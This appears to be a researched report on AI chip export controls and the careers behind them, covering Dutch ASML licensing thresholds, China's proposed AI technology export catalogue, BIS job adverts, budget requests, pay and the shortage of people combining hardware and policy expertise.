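Supporters reply that a ban on buying chips makes no sense if renting them is legal. As Representative Bill Huizenga put it, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." They add that a ban on rentals would make permission to buy chips more valuable in negotiations. That argument is weaker now that Beijing is pushing its companies towards Chinese chips and has shown little enthusiasm for the H200. The objection that controls will drive China to build its own chips is also weaker, because China is already doing so.

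Some researchers doubt that the controls can do what their supporters hope. CSIS's review found that Chinese workarounds were repeatedly underestimated. In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum argued that the remote-access bill and a companion bill on AI systems would probably hold back American developers too. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, Rhodium Group compares a looser, deal-making approach with strict enforcement and expects policy to end up somewhere between the two. An agency needs to be able to consult such researchers before it writes a rule, because they are the most likely to spot ways around it.

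The worry about concentrated power applies most clearly to the House bill. If "remote access" includes finished software, the Commerce Secretary could decide which foreigners may use an American AI model. The department already tried something similar in 2026, when it told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence to export two of its models or release them to foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off access. IAPS found it unclear whether the department's existing powers covered this requirement.

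IAPS recommends that Congress specify in law what BIS may and may not control, so that officials rely less on powers meant for other purposes. High thresholds also help, because they exempt small users. Neither measure protects a mid-sized cloud company that has to apply for licences while competing with Amazon or Microsoft, which can afford whole departments to handle them. Researchers who propose a new check could estimate its cost to a company with fifty employees, using figures that cloud companies already have.

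## Jobs outside the United States

Most US government posts in this field are open only to US citizens. The governments of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea do similar work, because each decides what its companies in the chip supply chain may export.

### Who issues licences

| Place | Licensing authority | Controls that matter for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The minister for foreign trade, working with Customs | Lithography machines; some equipment for adding films, cleaning and inspection |
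| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, since July 2023 |
| Taiwan | International Trade Administration | Chips and equipment; sales to listed buyers such as Huawei |
| South Korea | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources | Chips and equipment; know-how for making memory |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Joint Unit | Technology for the newest transistor designs, since 2024 |
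| European Union | Each member state's own authority | A common list of dual-use items |

There is little public evidence on technical staff at any of these authorities. GAO at least counted the positions at BIS year by year in its audit, but nothing comparable seems to exist for these authorities.

CISTEC, a nonprofit that specialises in security export controls, helps Japanese exporters, partly by explaining other governments' rules. In August 2026, for example, CISTEC (2026) translated and analysed China's decision to review exports of drones and drone parts to the United States case by case. This work requires people who read Chinese and know the products, but the number CISTEC employs is not public.

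In Taiwan and South Korea, much of the work is applying American law. Because of the foreign direct product rules, compliance staff at TSMC or Samsung have to check a sale against US rules as well as their own government's. South Korea also has a public agency, the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry, that helps determine whether a product needs a licence. An engineer there probably does classification work similar to a BIS licensing officer's.

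Britain has no leading-edge fab, but Arm, in Cambridge, designs processor cores that other companies build into data-centre chips. A company can need an export licence just to email a design abroad. The Export Control Joint Unit, which handles applications, takes advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, so some of the technical judgement may come from outside the unit.

The EU has a common export control list, but national governments handle the licensing. In Germany, a federal office called BAFA licenses exports by companies such as Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines. New entries on the list traditionally came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on dual-use controls by consensus. Because Russia is a member, the group has struggled to agree on new chip controls, and several governments have written their own.

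### How the Netherlands came to license ASML's machines

ASML already needed a Dutch licence to export its EUV machines, and the government had not let the company ship one to China. The argument after October 2022 was about the older deep ultraviolet machines, which print with 193-nanometre light.

On November 23, 2022, Dutch MPs asked the government for a letter on export controls for chip technology, to prepare for confidential briefings in December. The government replied with a public letter and a confidential annex, and refused to discuss other countries' positions. Officials gave MPs a closed technical briefing on December 8. The government then told them that no policy change was under consideration at that point. On March 8, 2023, it announced a policy change in a letter to parliament. *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), as the letter is titled, cited technological developments and the geopolitical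 context.

The rule came out in June and took effect on September 1. Its text, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), had to separate the machines that worried the government from those that make ordinary chips. It starts with resolution, the smallest feature a machine can print:

Resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Its best dry machines reach about 0.93.

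Immersion: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

Dry: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 52 nanometres

The limit is 45 nanometres, which excludes the dry machines. A second limit identifies the newer immersion machines by their overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with the one already on the wafer. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay matters because Chinese fabs make advanced chips on these machines by printing a single layer in several passes, and every pass has to line up with the last. A lawyer would probably not think of this, and neither would many chip engineers who have never worked on lithography.

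Who supplied this knowledge is not public. The Dutch government has said that it defines its controls as precisely as possible so that companies know when they must apply for a licence, which means someone has to choose technical thresholds. ASML is the obvious source. If so, the government depended on the company it was regulating for facts about the machines. BIS has a similar problem, though it at least has a formal advisory committee.

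In October 2023, the United States restricted two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contain some American parts. According to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), ASML struggled to keep up with separate licensing requirements in the two countries, and Dutch MPs asked what this meant for national sovereignty.

The Netherlands regained control from the United States over export licenses for some ASML lithography machines by adopting the American limit. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced wider controls from September 7, 2024, and the new rule borrowed American wording on lithography. US regulations do not apply to such a machine if the country it ships from also controls it. In its *Statement regarding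 Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML said that it would now apply to the Dutch government for licenses to export the two affected models.

A further revision, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), followed an update of the EU's common list. Machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less moved to that list, while those between 1.50 and 2.40 stayed under national control. The Dutch list also covers equipment designed to raise a controlled machine's output by 1% or more, so a Chinese fab can't easily get around a refusal by upgrading a machine it already has.

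The arrangement with Washington is now in trouble. A US bill, the MATCH Act, would place sweeping restrictions on ASML's business in China. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. Dutch officials would then have few Chinese applications left to decide.

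### How the Dutch procedure differs

A Dutch exporter applies to Customs for an export licence, naming the destination, the buyer and the end user. Customs can ask for the contract, technical specifications and a statement about the end use. The application form from the Belastingdienst (the tax authority) can also be used for a *sondage*, or trial application.

Under the Dutch rule, the minister issues the licence, and there is no equivalent of the American system, in which three other departments can object and appeal. A Dutch engineer therefore has fewer people to persuade, but if the Foreign Ministry misjudges a machine, no other department has a published right to challenge the decision.

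The rule covers exports from the Netherlands to places outside the EU, whereas US law also covers a chip's later resales abroad. Lithography machines are also much harder to smuggle than servers because they are huge and need regular servicing by specialists. Dutch officials probably spend less time than BIS agents looking for missing goods and more time assessing what a known fab will do with a machine.

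Governments outside the United States still need their own evidence. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US officials had raised concerns with ASML about its technology in China. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs told parliament that Dutch authorities base enforcement decisions on objective facts and an independent assessment of the risk. To make that assessment, the Dutch government needs staff who can judge technical claims from US officials.

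There are probably few such posts. When the 2023 rule came out, the government expected 24 licence applications at first and then 20 a year. It estimated that the rule would cost companies €20,000 to €54,000 a year in total, or €1,000 to €2,700 per application. Later rules covered more equipment, so the number of applications has probably risen, but it is still unlikely to keep a large team of lithography specialists busy.

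In 2025 the Dutch customs service, Douane, advertised for an expert on export controls and sanctions at its Groningen office, which houses the Central Import and Export Office. The expert decides whether goods may enter, leave or cross the country and issues the licences, sometimes together with the Foreign Ministry. The post covers strategic goods in general, so a chip engineer who took it would have to learn about many other products.

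The Dutch Foreign Ministry publishes a list of the dual-use licences it has granted, so outsiders can see more of the results of licensing than in the United States, where the law keeps licensing information confidential. In August 2025 the television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked the ministry whether the list was complete for China and whether the licences allowed military use.

### China's controls on AI technology

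China's commerce ministry is the main licensing authority for dual-use exports, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. With the science ministry, it keeps a separate catalogue of banned and restricted technologies. Companies may not export the banned ones and need a licence for the restricted ones, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. For any other technology, they only have to register the contract.

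On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export (Announcement No. 48; China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted, according to the Ministry of Commerce's answers to reporters in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Exporting AI that generates malicious code would be banned, while exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence. The draft also covers technology for designing AI chips with several dies placed or stacked in one package, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

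The proposal created work before it became final. Since October 16, companies have had to register any export of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. They must name the recipient, the country, the technology, its use and the expected price. Registration also applies when a Chinese owner of the technology comes under foreign control, so takeover lawyers have to know the list. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, which said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them abroad.

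Once the final catalogue is in force, classification will depend on how a customer uses a model. Suppose that a developer in Hangzhou sells a bank in Malaysia the use of a model that contains restricted technology:

- If the bank reaches the model through an app or over the internet, the developer needs no licence.
- If the developer installs it on its own cloud servers in Malaysia, it needs a licence but may qualify for an automatic one.
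- If the developer installs it on the bank's servers, it probably needs an ordinary licence.

Technology that has appeared in open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, so somebody also has to decide what is already public. If a developer has released a model but kept its training methods secret, only an engineer who knows both can say which part the exemption covers.

The exemption for online access may not last. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

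The Chinese and American rules can apply to the same computing centre. China plans automatic licences for technology that its companies send to their own centres abroad, while the US remote-access rule can require a licence for the chips in those centres. A Chinese cloud company in Malaysia therefore needs staff who understand both sets of rules.

The commerce ministry says it consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies on the draft. Little is public about the technical staff who handle the registrations. Chinese civil servants must be Chinese citizens.

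### Work open to people without US citizenship

Government jobs in other countries often have nationality or residence requirements, and most require the local language. Companies probably offer the widest choice. ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC and Samsung all need people who can classify products and deal with more than one licensing authority. A US passport is a disadvantage for some of this work because the October 2022 rule restricts what Americans may do for Chinese fabs. When the rule came out, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

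Research is the other main option. SIPRI, in Stockholm, studies export controls. Interface, a think tank in Berlin, and DSET, a research institute in Taipei, publish on the chip supply chain. Epoch AI's staff work remotely from several countries. GovAI, in Britain, runs short fellowships for people entering the field.

These organisations rarely seem to advertise jobs specifically on chip controls, so a candidate may have to look for broader jobs in AI governance, trade or Chinese policy. The fellowships don't always require a hardware background. For example, Yablonskaya, who wrote *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* for AI governance researchers, studied law in Chinese at Fudan University in Shanghai, is head of legal at an AI company and will join GovAI as a fellow in 2027.

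One person's route is weak evidence about hiring, but there is clear demand for people who can read foreign rules. CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents* provides English translations of the Dutch chip controls and related letters to parliament. A translator who does not know what "overlay" means could easily get the most important number in the controls wrong.

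## Which backgrounds are hired for which posts

BIS advertised in 2026 for engineers, export policy analysts and criminal investigators. Engineers need an engineering degree or something close to it, while analysts and investigators don't need a degree. Chip experience counts most for engineering posts, but most of the new posts BIS has asked Congress to fund are for investigators.

### What the 2026 adverts ask for

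The nine adverts below appeared on USAJOBS, the federal government's job site. All nine posts require US citizenship and a Top Secret/SCI clearance, which covers intelligence from especially sensitive sources. Most are graded GS-12 or above on the main federal pay scale. Candidates generally need a year of the listed experience at a level equal to the next grade down, but it can be from outside government.

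| Post and grade | Main duties | Degree | Required experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| General engineer, GS-13 rising to GS-14 | Studying how controlled technology could leak; advising on particular sales | Engineering or equivalent | Using engineering to analyse policies on semiconductors, lasers, AI or electronics |
| General engineer, GS-13/14 | Serving as an expert in two or more fields, such as advanced computing and semiconductors | Engineering or equivalent | As above, across more fields, plus technical reports |
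| General engineer, GS-14 | Analysing computing chips, cloud services and chipmaking equipment; processing licence applications | Engineering or equivalent | As above, plus acting as lead engineer on complex projects |
| General engineer, GS-15 | Forming regulatory policy; resolving technical disputes | Engineering or equivalent | Licence applications and classifications; acting as lead engineer |
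| Computer engineer (cybersecurity), GS-12/13 | Finding weaknesses in telecoms, networks and computers | Engineering or equivalent | Technical security evaluations |
| Electronics engineer, GS-11/12 | Licensing exports of sensors and lasers | Engineering or equivalent | Reviewing specifications and export-control documents |
| Export policy analyst, GS-13/14 | Reviewing cases that reach the Operating Committee | None | Analysing regulatory and compliance issues |
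| Criminal investigator, GS-13 | Developing leads, interviewing, serving warrants | None | Gathering evidence, interviewing, writing reports |
| Criminal investigator, GS-14, Export Control Officers Division | Supporting end-use checks; working with foreign governments | None | Investigating export violations or leading related operations |

The April 2026 USAJOBS advert for a GS-13 engineer comes closest to describing someone from a fab. Its examples of semiconductor manufacturing are "material characterization, electrical testing, process modeling, or yield analysis". Process modelling means simulating the steps in making a chip, and yield analysis means working out why some chips on a wafer fail.

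The advert requires a year of using that experience "to analyze policies". Read literally, this excludes an engineer who has spent ten years raising yields and has never looked at a regulation. Recruiters may read it more generously, but an applicant would be wise to mention any work on export classification or technical standards in the résumé, which is limited to two pages.

Someone with a degree in physics, chemistry or computer science can meet the degree requirement after at least a year of professional engineering under an engineer's supervision, though BIS would ordinarily expect several years or a plan of intensive training. Many process engineers studied chemistry or physics, and many machine-learning engineers studied computer science, so this route is relevant to both groups. A machine-learning engineer who has only worked in software teams may have trouble showing that the supervision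 counts.

Seniority in industry doesn't fully transfer to government. The GS-15 advert on USAJOBS requires experience with export licence applications and commodity classifications, so a chief engineer who has never handled either would have to enter at a lower grade. A company's head of product classification might qualify at GS-15.

The electronics engineer advert on USAJOBS is the only one of the nine that accepts a doctorate in place of experience, at GS-11. The post pays $85,447 to $111,087 at that grade. It covers sensors and lasers in a division for maritime, missile and aerospace technology, so someone in the post could learn licensing but would deal with few AI chips, if any.

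For computing engineers, the work also depends on which office a post belongs to. The two cybersecurity posts advertised on USAJOBS seem to be in the office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, since the advert refers to "ICTS". The advert covers advanced computers and networking, which sounds close to the work on remote access, but according to Kessler that office currently works mainly on software and hardware in cars. An engineer who wanted to work on chip exports could spend a year on connected vehicles instead.

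### Engineers

A fab process engineer could start by reviewing licence applications for chipmaking equipment. If a Chinese fab says it will use a machine to make 28-nanometre chips, the engineer can check whether the rest of the order fits a 28-nanometre production line or a more advanced one.

Yield matters for policy too. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 60 dies the size of the H100's. Suppose that analysts know a Chinese fab can process 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips of that size, but not how many of the dies work:

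At 30% yield: 10,000 × 60 × 0.3 = 180,000 working dies a month

At 60% yield: 10,000 × 60 × 0.6 = 360,000 working dies a month

Doubling the assumed yield doubles the estimate of a fab's usable chip output, even if the fab buys no new machines. A process engineer can say what yield is plausible for a new production line and which purchases would raise it.

Most process engineers specialise in a few of the hundreds of steps in making a chip. They may know little about what happens after a chip leaves the fab, so they would need help with a case about a cloud company. The April post suits them, as does classifying products for a toolmaker such as ASML or Applied Materials. They would also use their knowledge in CSET's supply-chain research.

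Chip designers are better able to judge whether a chip is as slow as its data sheet claims. Companies often sell chips with some of the calculating units switched off, partly so that they can use dies with small defects. If an application describes such a chip, a designer will ask how the company disabled the units. Blowing tiny fuses on the die disables them permanently, but a buyer may be able to remove a firmware restriction by replacing the firmware.

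The GS-14 advert on USAJOBS fits a senior designer, since it lists computing chips first among its technologies. Another USAJOBS advert, for an expert in two or more fields, would suit a designer who has also worked on AI software. Designers usually lack experience of writing a limit that a court could enforce, or of judging whether a buyer is genuine. They may also have a conflict of interest. BIS engineers must file a confidential financial disclosure report, and someone with a large holding of Nvidia shares would probably have to sell them or stay out of cases that affect the company. Nvidia and AMD also need designers for their own classification work, where owning the shares is not an obstacle.

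Data-centre engineers and machine-learning engineers both know AI computing, but they can do different work from their first day. The data-centre engineer can tell from network plans whether two sites work as one, which decides some cases under the remote-access rule. The machine-learning engineer can tell whether a customer's use of the chips looks like training a language model or running a recommender system. Neither is likely to know much about chip manufacturing, and the machine-learning engineer may never have seen a power contract.

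The same GS-14 post covers cloud services, so either could apply if they meet the degree requirement. Cloud companies need both for checking their customers. Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips exist and who has them depend on the same knowledge. Think tanks and nonprofits don't have to follow the federal rules on degrees and grades.

### Trade specialists, lawyers and economists

A compliance specialist from a chip or server company knows the licensing process from the applicant's side. From the first day, the specialist can check an application for missing documents, match the product to its control-list code and judge whether a company could follow a proposed condition. But if the data sheet is wrong, the specialist will probably miss the error and misclassify the chip.

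The export policy analyst posts fit this background best. The GS-13 advert on USAJOBS requires experience with regulatory and compliance issues, so somebody from banking or telecoms regulation could apply. At GS-14, the experience must be in export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Policy Analyst*, a copy of a 2026 advert, says the analyst will draft the Operating Committee's decisions and prepare briefings for the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. In a disputed case like the invented Malaysian sale, the analyst would write up the chair's decision.

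Some policy analysts process licence applications themselves. In a GS-14 job advertised on USAJOBS, the analyst handles applications that involve embargoes and items controlled to prevent crime, and has to look up how officials decided earlier cases. So BIS hires some licensing staff who aren't engineers, though probably for cases where the buyer matters more than the specifications.

Lawyers can draft definitions, find gaps in the wording and work out where a company counts as "headquartered" when it is owned through several holding companies. None of the nine adverts requires a law degree. A lawyer could apply for the policy analyst posts, but a separate office of Commerce Department lawyers gives BIS its legal advice. Law firms, companies and congressional committees are other likely employers. Lawyers tend to lack a sense of technical scale, and may write a clear threshold without noticing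 that next year's gaming card will exceed it.

An economist can estimate what a control costs, who pays and whether buyers will switch to another supplier. For example, the January 2026 policy on the H200 links a company's sales to China with its American sales, so a seller has a reason to count as many American sales as possible. An economist would check whether the reported US sales match demand from American data centres or include chips that a distributor is storing. Economists tend to know less about which chips can replace each other, and a model that treats the H20 and the H200 as interchangeable would produce useless estimates.

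Someone early in a career could consider BIS's trade and industry analyst post, which is more junior than most in the table. The post, advertised on USAJOBS, starts at GS-9 and can lead to GS-13. The analyst studies American industries that matter to national security and works on Section 232 investigations, which can lead to tariffs on imports. This work is separate from BIS's export licensing, but both involve semiconductors. Outside government, an economist could look at CSIS's economics programme, RAND or Rhodium Group.

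### Investigators and China specialists

Criminal investigators can interview a broker or write a subpoena on their first day. The GS-13 advert on USAJOBS requires a year of experience in gathering evidence, working with other law-enforcement bodies, conducting interviews or record searches, and writing reports. It doesn't require any knowledge of chips. An investigator from the FBI or a customs agency could therefore move into the job easily, but would need an engineer to explain why a server full of cheap parts isn't an AI server.

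A chip engineer would find it difficult to move the other way and become a BIS investigator. New investigators must normally start before their 37th birthday, but there are exceptions for some veterans and people who have already served in federal law enforcement, and BIS can waive the limit. Investigators carry a firearm, complete basic training in Georgia, cannot telework and must agree to move to any of the enforcement offices. They get 25% extra pay for being available outside normal hours. A mid-career engineer with children in school is unlikely to apply.

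The officers who support checks abroad come from the same profession. In its GS-14 advert on USAJOBS, *CRIMINAL INVESTIGATOR Job in Washington, DC* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for experience such as investigating export violations or leading operations against illegal purchases of dual-use technology. If BIS recruits most of its export control officers this way, few of them will be able to recognise a dummy server without help.

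Intelligence analysts have much of the experience needed to start an investigation, such as combining company records, customs data and classified reports. They may lack practice in gathering evidence that will stand up in court. An analyst who has never worked with the police or prosecutors could have trouble meeting the requirements for the GS-13 investigator post. Such a person would be better suited to finding leads, at BIS or at a company like Nvidia.

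China specialists are well suited to the work, but none of the nine adverts requires Chinese. Someone who reads Chinese company records can trace an unfamiliar buyer to its parent company on the first day, a skill that chip engineering doesn't teach. A China specialist without a technical degree would have to apply as a policy analyst, with experience of regulation, or as an investigator. Employers that don't ask for Chinese will hire people with that skill only by chance, though BIS may get its Chinese-language research from other staff or from the intelligence agencies.

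China specialists are a better match for posts outside BIS. Rhodium Group and CSET both work on China's technology policy, and companies need people to check Chinese owners and suppliers. These specialists are weaker at judging which facts matter. For example, a sentence about the network between servers in a Chinese university's tender can reveal more than the university's name, but someone new to data centres could easily leave that sentence out of the translation.

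### Eight careers

The public careers below show how eight people reached this work. They include authors and officials whose names come up often in the debates over chip controls, and one newcomer.

| Person | Earlier background | Work on chips or AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Lennart Heim | Computer engineering | Researcher at GovAI, then RAND |
| Tim Fist | Machine-learning engineering; an AI hardware start-up | Researcher at CNAS |
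| Janet Egan | Australian government, including 5G security | Researcher at CNAS |
| Gregory Allen | Strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre | Led CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center |
| Alan Estevez | Pentagon logistics and purchasing | Head of BIS under President Biden |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Trade law | Head of BIS under President Trump |
| Thea Kendler | Justice Department lawyer on export-control cases | Head of Export Administration under President Biden |
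| Yablonskaya | Law, studied in Chinese; head of legal at an AI company | GovAI fellow from 2027 |

Three of the hires came from law, three from government or defence policy, and two from engineering. Both engineers went into research. None of the hires came from a chip fabrication plant.

These examples show which routes are possible, but the sample is too small to show how likely each one is. It also over-represents people who publish or hold leadership posts. The licensing officers who assess chips at BIS rarely have public biographies, and since the adverts for engineering posts require a technical background, a full staff list would probably include far more engineers. The table also contains little information about unsuccessful applicants, because people rarely publicise failed applications.

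### Where BIS wants to add posts

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, BIS asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Those positions make up the whole bureau, although some summaries, including Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, have called them all new. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) breaks down what BIS wants to add.

| Planned posts | Number | Backgrounds that fit |
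|---|---|---|
| Export enforcement agents | 290 | Investigators |
| Staff to generate leads and prosecute cases | 57 | Intelligence analysts, China specialists, perhaps lawyers |
| Export control officers abroad | 40 | Investigators with experience of foreign governments |
| Specialised engineers | 38 | Process engineers, chip designers, data-centre engineers |
| Section 232 staff | 40 | Economists, trade analysts |

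These groups seem to overlap. According to Kessler, the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, an increase of 370, whereas the agents, the lead and case staff and the officers abroad add up to 387. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) mentions another 23 support specialists alongside the 290 agents. Adding those 23 and the 57 lead and case staff to the agents gives exactly 370, so BIS has probably counted the officers abroad within the other groups. The number of new posts is then roughly:

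370 (enforcement) + 38 (engineers) + 40 (Section 232) = 448

1,077 − 448 = 629 existing positions

This is consistent with the 585 funded positions that GAO counted for fiscal 2024.

Engineers would fill only about one in twelve of the new posts. They would support enforcement cases, and each would have to serve about eight of the new agents as well as the existing ones. The request doesn't show a comparable increase for the engineers who draft rules or decide ordinary licence applications.

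Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that fines would cover the cost of new agents. That argument is harder to make for an engineer who improves a rule, since a company that obeys the rule pays no fine. This may be one reason the request favours enforcement so heavily, though the number of open cases is reason enough to want more agents.

### What Congress has funded

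Budget requests are a poor guide to how many people the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will hire. For fiscal 2026, the bureau requested $303 million and 830 positions, including 226 more in enforcement and 19 for specialised engineers (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Congress enacted $235 million (Torres, 2026), a little over three-quarters of the request. President Trump signed that budget on January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

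Congress does not appear to have enacted a full-year budget for 2027 by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version 32 to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). On September 1, Congress passed a stopgap to keep the government open until December 11 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). Stopgaps generally hold agencies near the previous year's funding, so BIS can replace people who leave but probably can't begin hiring 290 agents.

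The latest figure is more encouraging for applicants. A draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), dated November 12, would give BIS about $414 million, which is 92% of the request and 76% more than in 2026. The draft doesn't specify how many posts the money should fund, and both chambers would still have to agree on a final bill. Even then, new investigators would need a clearance before starting, so few would be working on cases until well into 2027.

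## Why few people combine hardware and policy skills

Funding new posts helps only if employers can find people to fill them. Engineers who understand export rules seem to be rare, but it is less clear how rare they are, or whether governments would have jobs for more of them.

### Counting the specialists

The best-known estimate is more than three years old. 80,000 Hours estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 people worked full time on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 on other parts of compute governance. It based these figures on asking around and adding up the people it knew of, with some allowance for uncertainty at the upper end.

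The total of 13 to 32 people includes only those working directly on these subjects to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It excludes, for example, a BIS engineer who had assessed chip exports for twenty years and an Intel employee who classified products for export. Including such people would probably bring the total into the hundreds.

No newer count seems to exist. *Technical governance*, a 2026 careers guide from 80,000 Hours, describes "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them" but gives no number for either. The claim also covers all technical work on AI policy, not only chips. The charity wants its readers to enter this field, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports several of the organisations that hire them.

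Demand has grown since 2023, when the charity was unsure whether governments would try to hire AI hardware experts directly. BIS's budget request for 2027 includes 38 specialised engineers, more than the upper end of the whole 2023 estimate.

Vacancy figures suggest a milder shortage. GAO reported that about 6% of Export Administration's posts were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, compared with 9% for the whole bureau. An office that could hardly find engineers would normally have more vacancies. But a post counts as filled even if the person in it lacks technical expertise, and exporters have complained that too few of the bureau's staff understand semiconductors.

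### Pay

Matt Borman left BIS in 2025 as a senior Export Administration official, after more than two decades at the bureau. He acknowledged that it has trouble hiring and keeping people, partly because they can earn more in industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. He has since become a trade lawyer at the firm Akin.

How much more an engineer can earn in industry than in government depends on the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026), an April advert for a GS-14 post, lists a salary of $143,913 to $187,093. New federal employees usually start at the bottom of the range unless the agency justifies higher pay, and reaching the top through ordinary step increases takes 18 years.

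Pay figures for chip engineers with exactly matching experience are hard to find, but two older figures give a rough guide. The median wage of US computer hardware engineers was $155,020 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nvidia, which has to disclose its median employee's total pay, reported about $301,000 for fiscal year 2025.

| Job | Annual pay | Shares included? |
|---|---|---|
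| BIS engineer at GS-14, Washington, 2026 | $143,913–$187,093 | None offered |
| Median US computer hardware engineer, May 2024 | $155,020 | No |
| Median Nvidia employee, fiscal 2025 | About $301,000 | Yes, at their value when granted |

A typical hardware engineer could therefore move to BIS without a large pay cut, while the median Nvidia employee would lose about half their pay. Both comparisons probably understate the gap, because the industry figures are older and BIS wants a senior technical expert, who would usually earn more than the median in industry.

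Shares also make leaving expensive. Companies usually hand them over across several years, and an employee who resigns loses any not yet received. An engineer with $300,000 of shares due over the next three years would give up the equivalent of two years' starting pay at GS-14.

Pay is a good explanation for why AI chip designers stay in their jobs, but not for why so few people learn both chip design and policy, since a policy analyst who mastered chip design could expect to earn more. It also doesn't explain why many BIS officials stayed for decades on federal salaries. The most useful evidence would be a record of how many engineers turned down a BIS offer and why, but the bureau doesn't seem to publish one.

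### The supply of engineers and the barriers to government work

The US chip industry has a significant shortage of talent, particularly in hardware design and manufacturing, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The review forecasts fewer new domestic graduates, partly because of cuts to research funding and the government's cancellation of up to $7.4 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

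The shortage of engineers is serious for a company that needs thousands of them, but policy employers need only dozens. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted about 345,000 jobs in the American industry in 2023, or about 9,000 for each of the 38 engineers BIS wants. The shortage probably affects policy employers mainly through pay, because fabs and design companies bid salaries up to levels the government can't match.

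The government's own hiring conditions reduce the pool more directly. On top of the citizenship, clearance and disclosure requirements, engineers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must pass drug tests before starting and at random afterwards. Most full-time graduate students in electrical engineering at American universities are foreign nationals, so the citizenship rule alone excludes many of the best-trained newcomers. The job is also in Washington, far from the chip industry's main centres in California, Arizona, Texas and Oregon, and BIS does not pay moving costs.

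There are no public figures on how many candidates drop out at each step, but think tanks offer a rough comparison. Most of their posts need no clearance and some are open to foreigners, yet 80,000 Hours describes a shortage of hardware experts across most policy organisations. Clearance and citizenship requirements therefore probably worsen the government's shortage without being its main cause.

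### Learning both subjects

People disagree about how much hardware knowledge a policy job needs, and the charity 80,000 Hours has itself given differing advice. Its 2023 guide said that the most sought-after expertise comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware. Its 2026 guide says that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington, and that many roles need less technical depth than people assume.

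Both views can be right because the jobs require different levels of hardware expertise. Someone with a computer science degree can explain to a senator's staff what a threshold on computing power does. Judging whether a Chinese fab's equipment order fits its stated purpose requires someone who has worked in a fab or spent years studying one.

The regulations seem quicker to learn, at least to a working level. Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until May 2025, said in an interview in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* that new agents could need months or longer to learn the export rules well enough to carry out an investigation. Even if an engineer needed a year or two, a lawyer would need much longer to become a chip designer. Lennart Heim and Tim Fist both went from engineering to policy, and it is hard to name anyone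 who made the opposite move.

No standard degree covers both subjects, and employers often want people who have already combined them. The April advert is for a senior technical expert in a field such as semiconductors or AI who has also monitored technology transfers and advised on the technical parts of policies. Few jobs outside government licensing and corporate export compliance involve all of that.

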